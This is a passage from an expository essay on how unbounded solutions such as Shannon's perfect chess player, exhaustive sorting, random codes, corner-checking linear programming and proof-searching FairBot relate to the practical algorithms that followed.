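Here K, Q, R, B, N and P count a side's kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns. D, S and I count its doubled, backward and isolated pawns, which are weaknesses, and M is the number of legal moves it has. If White is a knight ahead but has two more isolated pawns and five fewer legal moves, the position is worth 3 − 1 − 0.5 = 1.5. Shannon gave the king a value of 200 so that checkmate would outweigh everything else, and he called the weights 0.5 and 0.1 rough estimates.

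This evaluation function scores some won positions higher than others, which perfect play does not require. To a player with unlimited computation, every won position is worth +1, whether the advantage is tiny or mate is one move away. Shannon imagined two such players looking at the board and, before either had moved, agreeing to a draw or one of them resigning. A real player has to know that it is easier to win with an extra queen than with an extra pawn.

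The computer scientist Kenneth Regan measured this difference in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*. He used the program Stockfish to evaluate positions from games between people of similar strength, and compared the evaluations with the points the players went on to score. The expected score rises with the evaluation along a smooth S-shaped curve, which is steeper for players rated around 2600 than for players rated around 1600. The evaluation therefore corresponds to the chances of players who make mistakes, which depend on the players' skill and can't be determined from minimax values.

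Shannon described two ways to use the formula. A type A program examines every variation to the same depth, evaluates the final positions and works backward by minimax. Looking three moves ahead for each side takes about 10^9 evaluations, which would take more than 16 minutes at one per microsecond. The program would also play badly, because it might stop halfway through an exchange of queens and count White as a queen ahead when Black was about to recapture.

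A type B program has two additional functions. One checks whether a position is quiet, meaning that it has no checks or threatened captures. The program keeps looking ahead until it reaches a quiet position or a limit of perhaps ten moves. The other function decides which moves are worth exploring, and favours checks, captures and attacks. Shannon based this plan on the way people play. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot had asked chess masters to think aloud, and in Shannon's example the master examined 16 variations and only 44 positions. The idea of perfect play didn't help with choosing which moves to explore, because a perfect player examines everything.

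### Alpha-beta pruning

Shannon expected programs to save time by ignoring moves that looked unpromising, at the risk of missing a good one. Another method, alpha-beta pruning, saves an enormous amount of time without that risk. Suppose White has three moves, Black has three replies to each, and the program evaluates the resulting positions from left to right.

| White's move | Evaluations after Black's three replies | Minimax value |
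|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 4, 5 | 3 |
| B | 2, 7, 8 | 2 |
| C | 6, 1, 9 | 1 |

The program evaluates all three replies to A and finds that White can be sure of 3. The first reply to B is worth 2. Black could choose it, so B is worth at most 2, less than A, and the program can skip the other replies. The first reply to C is worth 6, so C could still be better than A. The second is worth 1, which rules C out, so the program skips the third. It chooses A, as full minimax would, after six evaluations instead of nine.

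In a deeper tree, the program tracks two numbers. Alpha is the value White has already secured elsewhere in the tree, and beta is the value Black can already hold White to. Once the search has shown that a position's value cannot lie between them, the program stops examining that position.

The saving depends on the order in which the program examines the moves. If it had looked at Black's best reply to C first, it would have needed only five evaluations. If it had examined C, then B, then A, and always left Black's best reply until last, it would have needed all nine.

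Knuth and Moore (1975), in *An Analysis of Alpha-Beta Pruning*, worked out the best case. If every position offers w moves and the program looks d single moves ahead, it must evaluate at least

w^⌈d/2⌉ + w^⌊d/2⌋ − 1

final positions, where the brackets mean rounding d/2 up and down. With three moves and a depth of two, this gives 3 + 3 − 1 = 5. With 30 moves and a depth of eight, it gives 1,619,999, compared with about 6.6 × 10^11 for full minimax.

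The exponent is halved because proving a position's value takes only two parts. The first shows that White can get at least that value by considering one good move for White at each turn and all of Black's replies, which makes 30^4 variations at depth eight. The second shows in the same way that Black can prevent White from getting more. The two parts share one variation, which accounts for the −1. In 1913, Zermelo had already defined a forced win using a set of variations that covers all of Black's options.

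Alpha-beta pruning lets a program search up to twice as far ahead for the same work, but it does not make perfect play practical. In the best case, it would reduce Shannon's 10^120 variations to about 2 × 10^60. Checking one per microsecond would still take about 6 × 10^46 years.

John McCarthy criticised a planned chess program in 1956 because it lacked alpha-beta pruning, though its designer was not convinced. *The Alpha-Beta Heuristic* (Edwards and Hart, 1961), a memo at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described the method. McCarthy later wrote in *Human-Level AI Is Harder than It Seemed in 1955* that human players prune this way, yet Turing, Shannon and other early chess programmers had not noticed it. He credited Hart and Levin, and independently Brudno, with proving that the method gives the same answer as minimax.

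Programmers could adopt alpha-beta pruning, the most important shortcut in computer chess, knowing that it would never change the value of a search. The unbounded solution contributed the exact definition of the minimax value needed to prove this. Shannon had that definition, but he did not find the shortcut.

### A theoretical limit that was too generous

Programmers also used the best case as a target. They tried to examine the strongest moves first, for example by searching to a shallow depth and using the results to order the moves for a deeper search. In *Nearly Optimal Minimax Tree Search?* (1994), Plaat, Schaeffer and colleagues measured how well this worked in strong programs for chess, checkers and Othello. At positions the programs had searched deeply, the first move they tried was good enough to end the search there more than 90% of the time. Other researchers had reported chess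 programs that examined only 1.2 to 2.2 times as many positions as the supposed minimum.

The minimum was wrong for real games, so there was more left to gain than this suggested. Knuth and Moore had assumed that every position offers the same number of moves and that no two variations lead to the same position. In chess, different orders of the same moves often lead to the same position, and a program that stores its results can reuse them. At a depth of nine, this reduced the minimum by a factor of four. When a variation has several refutations, a program can also save work by choosing one that gives the opponent few replies, such as a series of checks.

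Plaat and colleagues could not calculate the true minimum, because the amount of work one branch saves depends on which others the program has searched. They could show that it was significantly smaller than the figure programmers had been using. That figure came from a simplified theory and had been a useful target, but it led programmers to overestimate how close they were to the minimum. Plaat and colleagues also used the finding to improve search in practice, by having the program check whether any available move leads to a stored result before it searches further.

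### Deep Blue

Deep Blue grew out of a series of machines that Feng-hsiung Hsu and his colleagues began building at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1980s. One of them, Deep Thought, examined about 700,000 positions a second and in 1988 became the first machine to beat a grandmaster in a tournament. Its successor at IBM, Deep Thought 2, examined 3 to 5 million a second and played at a rating of nearly 2600, about 200 points below Kasparov.

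Researchers disagreed about whether more speed would close this gap. According to Regan, Hans Berliner and his colleagues concluded in 1990 that deeper search without more chess knowledge would not produce a world champion in the foreseeable future. Hsu's group predicted a rating of 3400 for a machine that searched 14 or 15 single moves deep and followed some variations beyond 30. Both groups knew that a search to the end of the game would play perfectly, but they could not infer from this how much each additional move of depth would improve play. In some games, searching deeper can even make play worse.

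The 1997 machine had 30 connected computers, each with 16 special chess chips. Each chip had circuits for generating moves, evaluating positions and controlling an alpha-beta search. *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999) reports that one chip searched 2 to 2.5 million positions a second and that speed was secondary in its design. The whole machine averaged about 200 million positions a second, well below the combined capacity of its 480 chips. Alpha-beta search is hard to divide among processors because the positions one processor can skip depend on what the others have found.

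The designers gave priority to chess knowledge. They tried to include every evaluation term they could find in chess books, then added terms for the known weaknesses of computer players. They also left connections for extra hardware in case new weaknesses appeared. They had learned from watching Deep Thought 2 lose that gaps in a program's long-range knowledge had to be filled explicitly, and that a machine which searches more deeply should also be more selective.

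By a rough calculation, pruning let Deep Blue search nearly twice as far ahead. In three minutes, a typical allowance for a tournament move, it could examine about 3.6 × 10^10 positions. With 30 legal moves in each position, full minimax would have reached about seven single moves ahead, only one more than the six in Shannon's three-move search. Alpha-beta pruning with perfect move ordering would have reached nearly 14. A chart that Regan cites puts Deep Blue's depth at 13, not counting the forcing variations it searched more deeply.

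Deep Blue won the match by 3½ points to 2½. Six games are too few to establish that it was the stronger player. According to AI Impacts, the best program's rating passed the highest human rating in 2006. By then the leading programs ran on ordinary personal computers.

### Faster machines or better programs?

Hippke (2020), in *Measuring hardware overhang*, tried to separate the two by running a modern program at the speeds of old computers. He simulated 10,000 matches in which Stockfish 8 played slower versions of itself and a series of older programs. He slowed the program by limiting the number of positions it could search in a game, then used old benchmarks to match each limit to a processor speed and an approximate year.

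Stockfish 8 dropped to Kasparov's level when slowed to 68 million instructions per second. A 100 MHz 486 processor, which went on sale in 1994, runs about 70 million. The gap between the modern program and the best programs of the time was at most two to three orders of magnitude in computing, or slightly more than ten years. Hippke put the error at perhaps 20%, and certainly below 50%, for his computing estimates and at up to two years for the dates. He did not reduce the memory, although few 486 owners would have had as much.

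Hippke (2021), in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, repeated the measurement more directly. He counted the positions Stockfish examined for each move and estimated its rating each time he halved that number. Selected results show that extra computing helps much more at low speeds than at high ones.

| Positions examined per move | Estimated Elo rating |
|---|---|
| 17,476,000 | 3302 |
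| 1,092,000 | 3205 |
| 137,000 | 2977 |
| 68,000 | 2802 |
| 17,000 | 2439 |
| 4,300 | 1903 |

This time he concluded that Stockfish 8 would have reached Kasparov's level on a home computer in 1997, while the home programs available at the time reached it only around 2006. The date depends heavily on how long the program may think. By his figures, Kasparov's level takes about 80,000 positions a move. At the 1,000 positions a second he quotes for a 386 processor from 1989, the program would examine 180,000 in three minutes. His figures are therefore consistent with a much earlier date than 1997, though they come from a modern program with more memory than such a machine would have had.

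Deep Blue could examine several hundred thousand times as many positions as that per move. The comparison is loose, because programs count positions differently and these ratings come mainly from games between programs. Even so, it suggests that Stockfish's programmers had found far better ways to select which positions to examine.

In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, Hippke reversed the experiment by giving an older program more time. Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed about 32 times as much computing to match Stockfish 13, from 2021. The newer program is rated 379 points higher on one rating list and 631 points higher in Stockfish's own tests. Good home processors became about eight times faster between the two releases, and Stockfish 3 gained 189 points when given eight times as much computing. Hippke credited better algorithms with the remaining 50–70% of the progress.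 He tested only games of 30 seconds or less.

The improvements that produced these gains often give up the guarantee that alpha-beta pruning preserves. Regan credits two of them with much of the progress in software. In late move reduction, the program searches the most promising moves to full depth and the rest less deeply, so it may take longer to find a checkmate that begins with an unlikely move. In null-move pruning, the program tests what would happen if it passed its turn. If its position would still be good enough to end the search there, it doesn't look for a better move. This fails in positions where a player would prefer to pass because every legal move makes things worse.

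Alpha-beta pruning reduces the effective number of moves at each step from about 35 to about 6, and adding late move reduction can bring it below 2. If a program can examine a billion positions, it can look about 12 single moves ahead with 6 moves per step, or about 30 with 2. No theorem shows that late move reduction is safe in chess. Programmers adopted it because programs that used it won more games.

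That kind of testing takes a lot of computing too. Stockfish's developers play thousands of fast games to check a change, and programmers use large-scale trials to set the weights in modern evaluation functions. A program that would have run on a 1994 desktop might therefore have been impossible to develop in 1994. Hippke's figures compare the computing needed to run good and bad programs, but don't include the computing needed to discover the good ones.

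### Learned evaluation and play without search

The programs discussed so far all follow Shannon's outline of looking ahead, estimating the value of the final positions and working backward by minimax. AlphaZero departed from this outline in 2017. DeepMind gave it the rules but no human chess knowledge, and it trained a neural network by playing against itself. The network both evaluated positions and suggested which moves to examine, so AlphaZero searched far fewer positions than Stockfish. AI Impacts puts its rating at just below 3500.

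AlphaZero still looked ahead, but it judged a move by averaging the evaluations of the positions it had examined after that move, rather than by using minimax directly. Because it returned most often to the replies that looked strongest, the average moved toward the value of the best reply as the search went on. Minimax was therefore still a good description of what the search was approaching.

Alpha-beta search remained competitive after chess programs began learning how to evaluate positions. Hippke found that Leela Chess Zero, a program modelled on AlphaZero, needed about twice as much computing as Stockfish 8 to reach a rating of 3000 on an old processor. In 2020, Stockfish's developers added a neural network to evaluate positions but kept alpha-beta search. Stockfish 14 led a major rating list the following year with 3745 points.

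In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind trained a transformer, the kind of neural network used in language models, to play chess at grandmaster level without looking ahead. They trained it to predict Stockfish's judgements of positions, which Stockfish had made using an approximation to minimax, so the searching was done before the game began. The result resembles Shannon's dictionary of positions, which he thought a chess master or a search could fill in. The network is far smaller than the dictionary because it generalises to positions outside its training data, but it also makes mistakes.

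### The parts of chess that computers have solved

Programmers have also run the exact procedure on problems small enough for it. In 2007, Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues proved that checkers on the ordinary board is a draw with best play. For chess, endgame tables give the correct result for every position with up to seven pieces, including the kings. To make such a table, a program starts from the checkmates and works backward, storing the value of each position. This combines Shannon's backward calculation with his dictionary. The seven-piece tables take up 140 terabytes.

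These tables revealed things that good players had not known. In 1978, Ken Thompson, who had calculated the ending of king and queen against king and rook, challenged the grandmaster Walter Browne to win it against a computer. Experts believed the rook had to stay near its king. As Regan recounts, the computer moved the rook away and held out much longer than anyone expected. Browne failed at his first attempt. After a lot of study he tried again, and succeeded on the last move the fifty-move rule allowed. With seven pieces, the longest forced win takes 545 moves.

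Perfect knowledge of these endings adds surprisingly little to a strong program. Hippke estimates in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* that seven-piece tables add about 50 rating points. Most games between strong programs are presumably decided before so few pieces remain.

A general shortcut to perfect play is unlikely. Complexity theorists study chess on an N × N board, with more pieces as N grows. They have proved that without a fifty-move rule, any method for deciding who wins needs time that grows exponentially with the size of the board. The proof doesn't depend on any unproved conjecture. With a suitable version of the fifty-move rule, the problem is PSPACE-hard, like finding a good first move in generalised Chomp and Hex, and whether it needs exponential time is unknown. Neither result rules out a shortcut for the ordinary board, but nobody has found one.

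### How much the perfect player contributed

Shannon explained perfect chess in a single paragraph, which he published together with his plan for a practical program. The history of chess therefore cannot show whether researchers who lack an unbounded solution should spend years looking for one, as Soares recommends for the diamond-maker. It is better evidence about the work that remains after they find one. For chess, this included evaluation functions, move ordering, special hardware and decades of testing.

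It is also unclear whether programmers needed Shannon's paragraph. Shannon observed that good players calculate variations until the position is quiet and then judge the result. A programmer who copied them might have written a limited search without considering a complete one. But that programmer would have found it harder to prove that alpha-beta pruning is safe, and could not have made an endgame table without an exact account of how the value of one position depends on the next. The question is hard to settle because everyone who wrote a serious chess program could have read Shannon.

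Two features of chess made the move from theory to practice unusually easy. Its rules define success completely, so an ideal player and a real program have the same goal. Losing also did little harm, so programmers could lose thousands of games while finding out which shortcuts worked. Soares and Yudkowsky use chess as an example of an exact definition that proved useful, but chess programmers could always run experiments.

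## Whether practical methods resemble the unbounded solution: codes, sorting, linear programming and cooperating programs

Most chess programs have kept the outline of Shannon's perfect player, though they examine only a tiny part of the game tree. One reader of Yudkowsky's work doubted that chess was representative. With unlimited computing, a program can sort a list by trying every order until it finds a sorted one, but no practical sorting program does anything like this.

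Another reader replied that people understand a problem in three stages. At first they can't write a program to solve it, then they can write an absurdly wasteful one, and finally they can write one that a real computer can run. On this view, the wasteful program is progress even if it looks nothing like the practical one, but that doesn't show that it helps anyone find the practical one. Sorting, error-correcting codes, linear programming and programs that cooperate after reading each other's code all have unbounded solutions, and the practical methods resemble them to very different degrees.

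### Sorting without trying every order

Twenty items have 20!, or about 2.4 × 10^18, possible orders. A computer that checked a billion orders a second could take 77 years to find the right one. Merge sort, which John von Neumann programmed in 1945, splits the list in half, sorts each half the same way, and merges the halves by repeatedly comparing their front items and taking the smaller. It sorts 20 items in at most 69 comparisons.

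Merge sort uses no part of the exhaustive search. The first complete order it builds is the correct one. Both programs define a sorted list as the original items arranged so that none is larger than the next. But people who sorted cards by hand already understood that, so the exhaustive program probably never helped anyone.

Programmers never search the set of possible orders, but they can use its size to work out how much work is unavoidable. A comparison has two outcomes, so 61 comparisons can distinguish at most 2^61 orders, or about 2.3 × 10^18. This is slightly less than 20!, so any method that relies on comparisons needs at least 62 for some lists of 20 items. Merge sort's worst case is therefore within seven comparisons of the best possible, and it would be futile to look for a comparison method that never needs more than 40.

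### Error-correcting codes and Shannon's limit

Two years before his chess paper, Shannon used a similar kind of counting in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) to study how reliably people can send messages over a noisy channel, such as a radio link. Suppose the channel flips each bit independently with probability 11%. If the sender transmits each bit three times and the receiver takes the majority, 3.4% of the message bits still come out wrong. Sending five copies reduces this to 1.1%, but the rate, the number of message bits per transmitted bit, falls from 1/3 to 1/5. With repetition, the error can approach zero only if the rate does too.

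Shannon proved that it does not. A channel that flips bits with probability p has a capacity of

C = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

For every rate below the capacity C, some code makes the chance of error as small as the sender likes, provided the blocks are long enough. No code can do this at a rate above C. For p = 0.11, C is about 0.5.

His proof uses codes chosen at random. If each block has 1,000 bits and the rate is 0.4, a block carries a 400-bit message, so the code needs 2^400 codewords, one for each possible message. The designer chooses every bit of every codeword by tossing a coin. The receiver compares the received string with all the codewords and picks the one that differs from it in the fewest places.

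The channel flips about 110 of the 1,000 bits on average, and more than 140 in about one block in a thousand. If it flips 140 or fewer, the receiver makes a mistake only when some wrong codeword also lies within 140 flips of the received string. Fewer than 2^585 of the 2^1000 possible strings lie that close, so the probability that a particular wrong codeword is among them is below 2^−415. There are about 2^400 wrong codewords, so the chance that any of them is that close is below 2^−15, or about one in 30,000. Both kinds of failure become rarer with longer blocks.

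This calculation gives the error probability averaged over all randomly chosen codes, so at least one code must do as well as the average. The proof does not identify the best code, just as a strategy-stealing argument does not identify the winning move. This matters less for codes, because a low average means that most random codes are good.

Decoding is the difficult part, because the receiver must compare the received string with 2^400, or about 2.6 × 10^120, codewords. By coincidence, this is close to the number of variations Shannon later estimated for chess.

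In his doctoral research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, completed in 1960, Robert Gallager found a way to avoid the comparison. Every string in his low-density parity-check codes satisfies many parity checks, each of which requires a small group of bits to contain an even number of ones. If the received bits fail a check, at least one bit in that group is wrong. Each bit belongs to several groups, so the decoder can use the other bits in those groups to estimate how likely the bit is to be wrong, then repeat the process with the improved estimates. If each of 1,000 bits belongs to three groups, there are 3,000 links between bits and groups, and fifty rounds of updating each link in both directions take 300,000 steps.

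Gallager chose the groups partly at random. He kept Shannon's idea that a typical random code is good, but applied it only to codes with rules simple enough to use. These codes were demanding for 1960s computers, and most researchers neglected them until David MacKay, Radford Neal and others revived them in the 1990s.

Claude Berrou, Alain Glavieux and Punya Thitimajshima presented turbo codes in 1993. The sender encodes the same message twice with simple codes, shuffling the bits before the second encoding. Two decoders then exchange estimates of each bit until they settle on an answer. In tests, the codes came within one decibel of Shannon's limit, so they needed at most about 26% more signal power than the theoretical minimum. Theorists worked out only later how closely the decoder was related to Gallager's, so turbo codes are also evidence for building a practical method first. But their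 inventors could measure how close they had come to the ideal because Shannon had already derived the limit.

In 2009 Erdal Arıkan published polar codes and proved that they reach capacity on channels like this one. To send two bits, u₁ and u₂, the sender transmits their sum (counting 1 + 1 as 0) and then u₂. The receiver first estimates u₁ by adding the two received bits. The estimate is wrong when the channel flips exactly one of them, which happens 19.6% of the time. Once the receiver knows u₁, both received bits provide evidence about u₂. In effect, two channels of capacity 0.50 have become one of 0.29 and one of 0.71, leaving the total capacity unchanged.

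Arıkan applied the same step repeatedly to the resulting channels. Almost all become either nearly perfect or nearly useless, and the proportion that become nearly perfect approaches the capacity of the original channel. The sender puts the message on the good channels and puts fixed bits that the receiver already knows on the others. Encoding and decoding a block of n bits each take roughly n log₂ n steps, or about 10,000 for a block of 1,024. The 5G mobile phone standard uses polar codes for control signals and low-density parity-check codes for data.

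Practical codes close to Shannon's limit took about as long to arrive as Deep Blue did. Turbo codes came 45 years after his theorem and polar codes 61 years after it. None of these decoders compares a received string with every codeword, and they sometimes fail where a full comparison would succeed. Engineers kept the limit as a target, the use of long blocks and, in Gallager's case, random choice.

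### Linear programming: from every corner to a few

Linear programming, the method that finds Simon's cheapest adequate diet, chooses quantities to maximise or minimise a total under limits that are themselves simple sums. Suppose a baker has 8 hours of oven time and 7 kilograms of butter. A batch of buns takes 2 hours and 1 kilogram and earns 3 euros. A batch of cakes takes 1 hour and 2 kilograms and earns 2 euros. With x batches of buns and y of cakes, the baker wants to maximise 3x + 2y subject to

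2x + y ≤ 8, x + 2y ≤ 7, x ≥ 0, y ≥ 0.

The possible plans form a four-sided figure, and a best plan always lies at one of its corners. At the corners, the baker earns 0 from baking nothing, 7 from 3½ batches of cakes, 12 from 4 batches of buns, and 13 from 3 batches of buns and 2 of cakes, so the last plan is best.

An unbounded solution checks every corner. With 50 quantities and 100 limits, a corner is a point where 50 of the limits hold exactly, and there are about 10^29 ways to choose those 50. A computer that tried a billion of them a second would take about three trillion years.

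George Dantzig's simplex method, from 1947, starts at one corner and keeps moving along an edge to a better corner until no neighbouring corner is better. In the baker's problem, it can go from baking nothing to 4 batches of buns, then to 3 batches of buns and 2 of cakes. The method can safely stop when no neighbouring corner is better because the figure has no dents. If a better plan existed anywhere, the baker could move toward it in a straight line and earn more from the first step, so moving along at least one edge from the corner would also earn more.

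The baker can also confirm the answer without looking at any other corner. Multiplying the oven limit by 4/3 and the butter limit by 1/3, then adding them, gives 3x + 2y ≤ 13, so no plan can earn more than 13. Large linear programs have short proofs of this kind too. These proofs confirm the answer, as the two parts of an alpha-beta search do in chess, but with far less work.

The simplex method resembles its unbounded solution more closely than any of the codes do, because it searches the same set of corners but usually skips most of them. This resemblance did not explain why the method was fast. In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty constructed distorted cubes on which Dantzig's rule for choosing the next edge leads through every corner, and a cube in 50 dimensions has about 10^15 corners.

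Researchers found methods that are faster in the worst case by abandoning the search from corner to corner. In 1979 Leonid Khachiyan showed that the ellipsoid method, which encloses the best plans in a shrinking oval region, takes a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the length of the problem's description, though it was slow in practice. In 1984 Narendra Karmarkar published an interior-point method, which moves through the inside of the figure and approaches the best corner only at the end. Later interior-point methods became standard in commercial software, alongside the simplex method.

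Theorists kept asking whether the simplex method could have a similar guarantee. In 1957 Warren Hirsch suggested that on a figure with n flat sides in d dimensions, you can get from any corner to any other along at most n − d edges. Francisco Santos disproved this in 2010, but some larger number of edges, polynomial in n and d, might still always be enough. If no polynomial is enough, no rule for choosing edges can make the traditional simplex method polynomial, because on some figures even the shortest route is too long. Gil Kalai ran an online collaboration on the question in 2010, which did not settle it.

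On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture found by one of its AI models. Kalai (2026) describes it in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, along with two other results from the same day: a polynomial-time algorithm for certain two-player games with chance moves, and a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* that the linear programming algorithm makes no random choices and answers a question on Stephen Smale's list of open problems.

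"Strongly polynomial" means that the number of arithmetic operations depends only on how many quantities and limits there are. The guarantee for the ellipsoid method also depends on how many digits the numbers have. If the baker measured the butter to a millionth of a gram, the method might need more operations, even with the same two quantities and four limits. The new algorithm's guarantee does not depend on the number of digits. The slow ellipsoid method showed after 1979 that a theoretical guarantee does not make an algorithm fast in practice, so this one does not make the new algorithm faster in a bakery, but it settles how hard linear programming is in principle.

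The disproof shows how an unrealistic model can mislead. Sophie Huiberts, who studies the simplex method, points out in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that the theorists' model grossly oversimplifies real software, and that this oversimplification makes the negative result possible. Real programs do not visit only exact corners. For example, they often change the limits slightly, and Huiberts and her colleagues had already proved that simplex methods that do this run in polynomial time. The smallest figure in OpenAI's construction also has about 10^(10^19) dimensions, so no one will ever encounter it in practice.

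Changing the allowed moves produces a similar contrast. *Circuit Diameter of Polyhedra is Strongly Polynomial* (2026) shows that a polynomial number of moves is always enough if routes may also cut across the inside of a figure, in directions that edges would take if the limits were different.

Theorists have also started to borrow from practice. Huiberts (2026) writes in *Analyzing the simplex method by-the-book, or, what theory can learn from practice* that the simplex method is much faster than existing theory can explain. Her group's new analysis therefore takes its mathematical assumptions from the user manuals of working software. This reverses the order Soares recommends and resembles Carnot's study of engines that already ran.

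### Programs that cooperate by proof

The last case is a program that decides whether to cooperate by searching for a proof. The unbounded version puts no limit on the length of the proof, so no real computer could run it. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0, so each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. The outcome can change if the players are programs that can read each other's source code before choosing.

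Players can then submit CliqueBot, a program that cooperates if and only if its opponent's code is identical to its own. If both submit it, the programs cooperate, and neither player gains by submitting something else. Moshe Tennenholtz called such a pair a program equilibrium in 2004. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, as *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) notes, so reading code makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it.

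CliqueBot's cooperation is fragile, because adding a comment to one copy makes the two programs defect against each other. Simulating the opponent does not work either, at least in its simplest form, because each program would simulate the other simulating it, and so on forever.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a more flexible program called FairBot. It searches for a proof in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if such a proof exists and defects otherwise. As long as the axioms prove only truths, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so it can't be exploited.

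When two FairBots play each other, each finds a proof that the other will cooperate, as Vladimir Slepnev first showed. This is harder to see, because each appears to wait for proof of the other's cooperation. It follows from a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. If any formal system that contains Peano arithmetic proves "if P is provable in this system, then P", it also proves P.

Löb's theorem is surprising because "if P is provable, then P" seems to express only confidence in one's own proofs, yet a system can prove this sentence only when it can also prove P. If P is the false statement 0 = 1, the sentence amounts to a claim that the system never proves 0 = 1, and a system that proved this claim would also prove 0 = 1. This special case of Löb's theorem is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, the obstacle for agents that try to prove their successors reliable.

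The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence S that is equivalent to "if S is provable, then P". Gödel's methods make it possible to construct one. Suppose the system proves "if P is provable, then P". Then:

1. If S is provable, the system can prove both S and the fact that S is provable, and together these give P. The system can follow this reasoning, so it proves "if S is provable, then P is provable".
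2. Combining this with the assumption, the system proves "if S is provable, then P".
3. That sentence is equivalent to S, so the system has proved S.
4. Since it has proved S, it can also prove that S is provable. By step 2, it proves P.

For two FairBots, let P be the statement that both cooperate. If P is provable, each FairBot will find a proof that the other cooperates, and will therefore cooperate. Peano arithmetic can prove this implication from the programs' code, so by Löb's theorem it also proves P. The two programs can have different authors and programming languages, and in many cases they can even search for proofs in different formal systems.

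FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, and so gives up the extra point it would get by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. For this proof it uses a stronger system, which assumes that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Without that assumption, it could not rule out that FairBot would falsely prove that the defector cooperates, and so cooperate with it.

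| Program | Against one that always cooperates | Against one that always defects | Against FairBot | Against PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | defects | defects | defects | defects |
| FairBot | cooperates | defects | cooperates | cooperates |
| PrudentBot | defects | defects | cooperates | cooperates |

No program does best against every opponent, since someone could always write an opponent that defects against that program alone.

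Strictly, FairBot needs a hypercomputer, because it must defect when no proof exists, and no ordinary program can establish that none exists for every opponent by searching through infinitely many proofs. An ordinary computer can still calculate how such agents would act toward one another, because their choices depend only on short logical formulas. Two of the researchers who devised FairBot wrote a program that checked the results this way.

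### Limiting the length of the proofs

*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) studies a version of FairBot that examines only proofs of up to k characters and defects if it finds none, so it always stops. Two such programs cooperate with each other whenever k is large enough. When Critch put this case to dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, none gave the right answer with a valid argument, and most expected both searches to reach the limit without finding a proof.

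The bounded theorem requires every step of Löb's argument to fit within the limit. The steps fit because a single proof of fixed length covers all sufficiently large values of k. Applying it to a particular k adds little more than the characters needed to write k, and even 10^100 has only 333 binary digits. As k grows, the proof takes up a smaller share of the space allowed.

Critch extended the result to different programs with different limits on proof length. They cooperate if each is written to cooperate whenever it finds a sufficiently short proof that the other will, and if each allows longer proofs for opponents with longer code. With an efficient proof system, it is enough to raise the limit by slightly more than six times the square of the length of the opponent's code. An opponent with 1,000 characters of code would add about 6 million characters to the limit.

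This is much closer to a program that someone could run, and it came only two years after the unbounded version. But the theorem limits the length of the proofs, not the time spent looking for them. Even with only two symbols, there are 2^1000 strings of 1,000 characters to try. The theorem also guarantees that some k is large enough but doesn't give its value. Barasz and colleagues had already warned that the finite versions might take impossibly long, and described their results as showing only that such decision-making was possible, not practical.

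Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so an agent could ask its opponent to supply the proof together with its code. The agent would then not have to search for the proof itself, though someone would still have to find it beforehand. Finding the proof is becoming easier. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), researchers have expressed proof-based cooperation in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and built an automated system that writes the proofs for particular pairs of programs.

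ε-grounded FairBot is a practical program that uses no proofs. With a small probability ε, it cooperates without running a simulation. Otherwise, it simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move. When two of these programs meet, the chain of simulations has a chance ε of ending at each stage. With ε = 0.1, the chain takes ten stages on average to end, and then every program in it cooperates. However, a program that always defects can exploit this FairBot 10% of the time. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that an ε-grounded FairBot can also cooperate with a program that relies on proofs.

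The simulating program repairs the method that led to an infinite regress, and it does not use Löb's theorem. Like FairBot, it responds to what its opponent does rather than to how the opponent is written. Language models have developed other programs that analyse an opponent's code and adapt to it. They did so in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), where they played repeated games by submitting programs that could read each other.

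### Which unbounded solutions guided practice

| Problem | Unbounded solution | Practical methods | What carried over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | Try every order | Merge sort (1945) | The definition of a sorted list |
| Codes | Compare every codeword (1948) | Turbo codes (1993), polar codes (2009) | Capacity as a target, and long blocks |
| Linear programming | Check every corner | Simplex (1947), interior-point methods (1984) | The corners, for simplex only |
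| Cooperating programs | Search every proof (2014) | Random simulation | The principle of responding to behaviour |

The unbounded solutions to sorting and linear programming were easy to write and added little, because people already knew how to list the possible answers and recognise a good one. Engineers learned from Shannon's random codes that they did not have to keep giving up speed to make messages more reliable, which they could not have learned from the definition of a reliable message. The unbounded FairBot also showed that most people are wrong to assume that two such programs would wait for each other in vain.

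But a surprising result is not enough to guide practice. Engineers could calculate a channel's capacity with a short formula and compare any new code with that capacity, even if they could not explain why the code worked. Chess programmers had no such measure. Designers of cooperating programs know that two FairBots will cooperate if their limits are high enough, but the theorem does not give the required limits or the time a particular search will take.

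The practical methods also needed a small step to replace the search through every answer. Merge sort compares two front items, the simplex method moves to a neighbouring corner, and Gallager's decoder checks a few bits at a time. Nobody could have derived these steps from the unbounded solutions alone, because the steps depend on further facts about each problem, such as the fact that the baker's figure has no dents. For proof-based cooperation, the corresponding step would be a fast way to find the right proof. If automated provers supply one, programs may come to cooperate much as the unbounded FairBot does.

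## What a complete unbounded agent, AIXI, did and did not clarify

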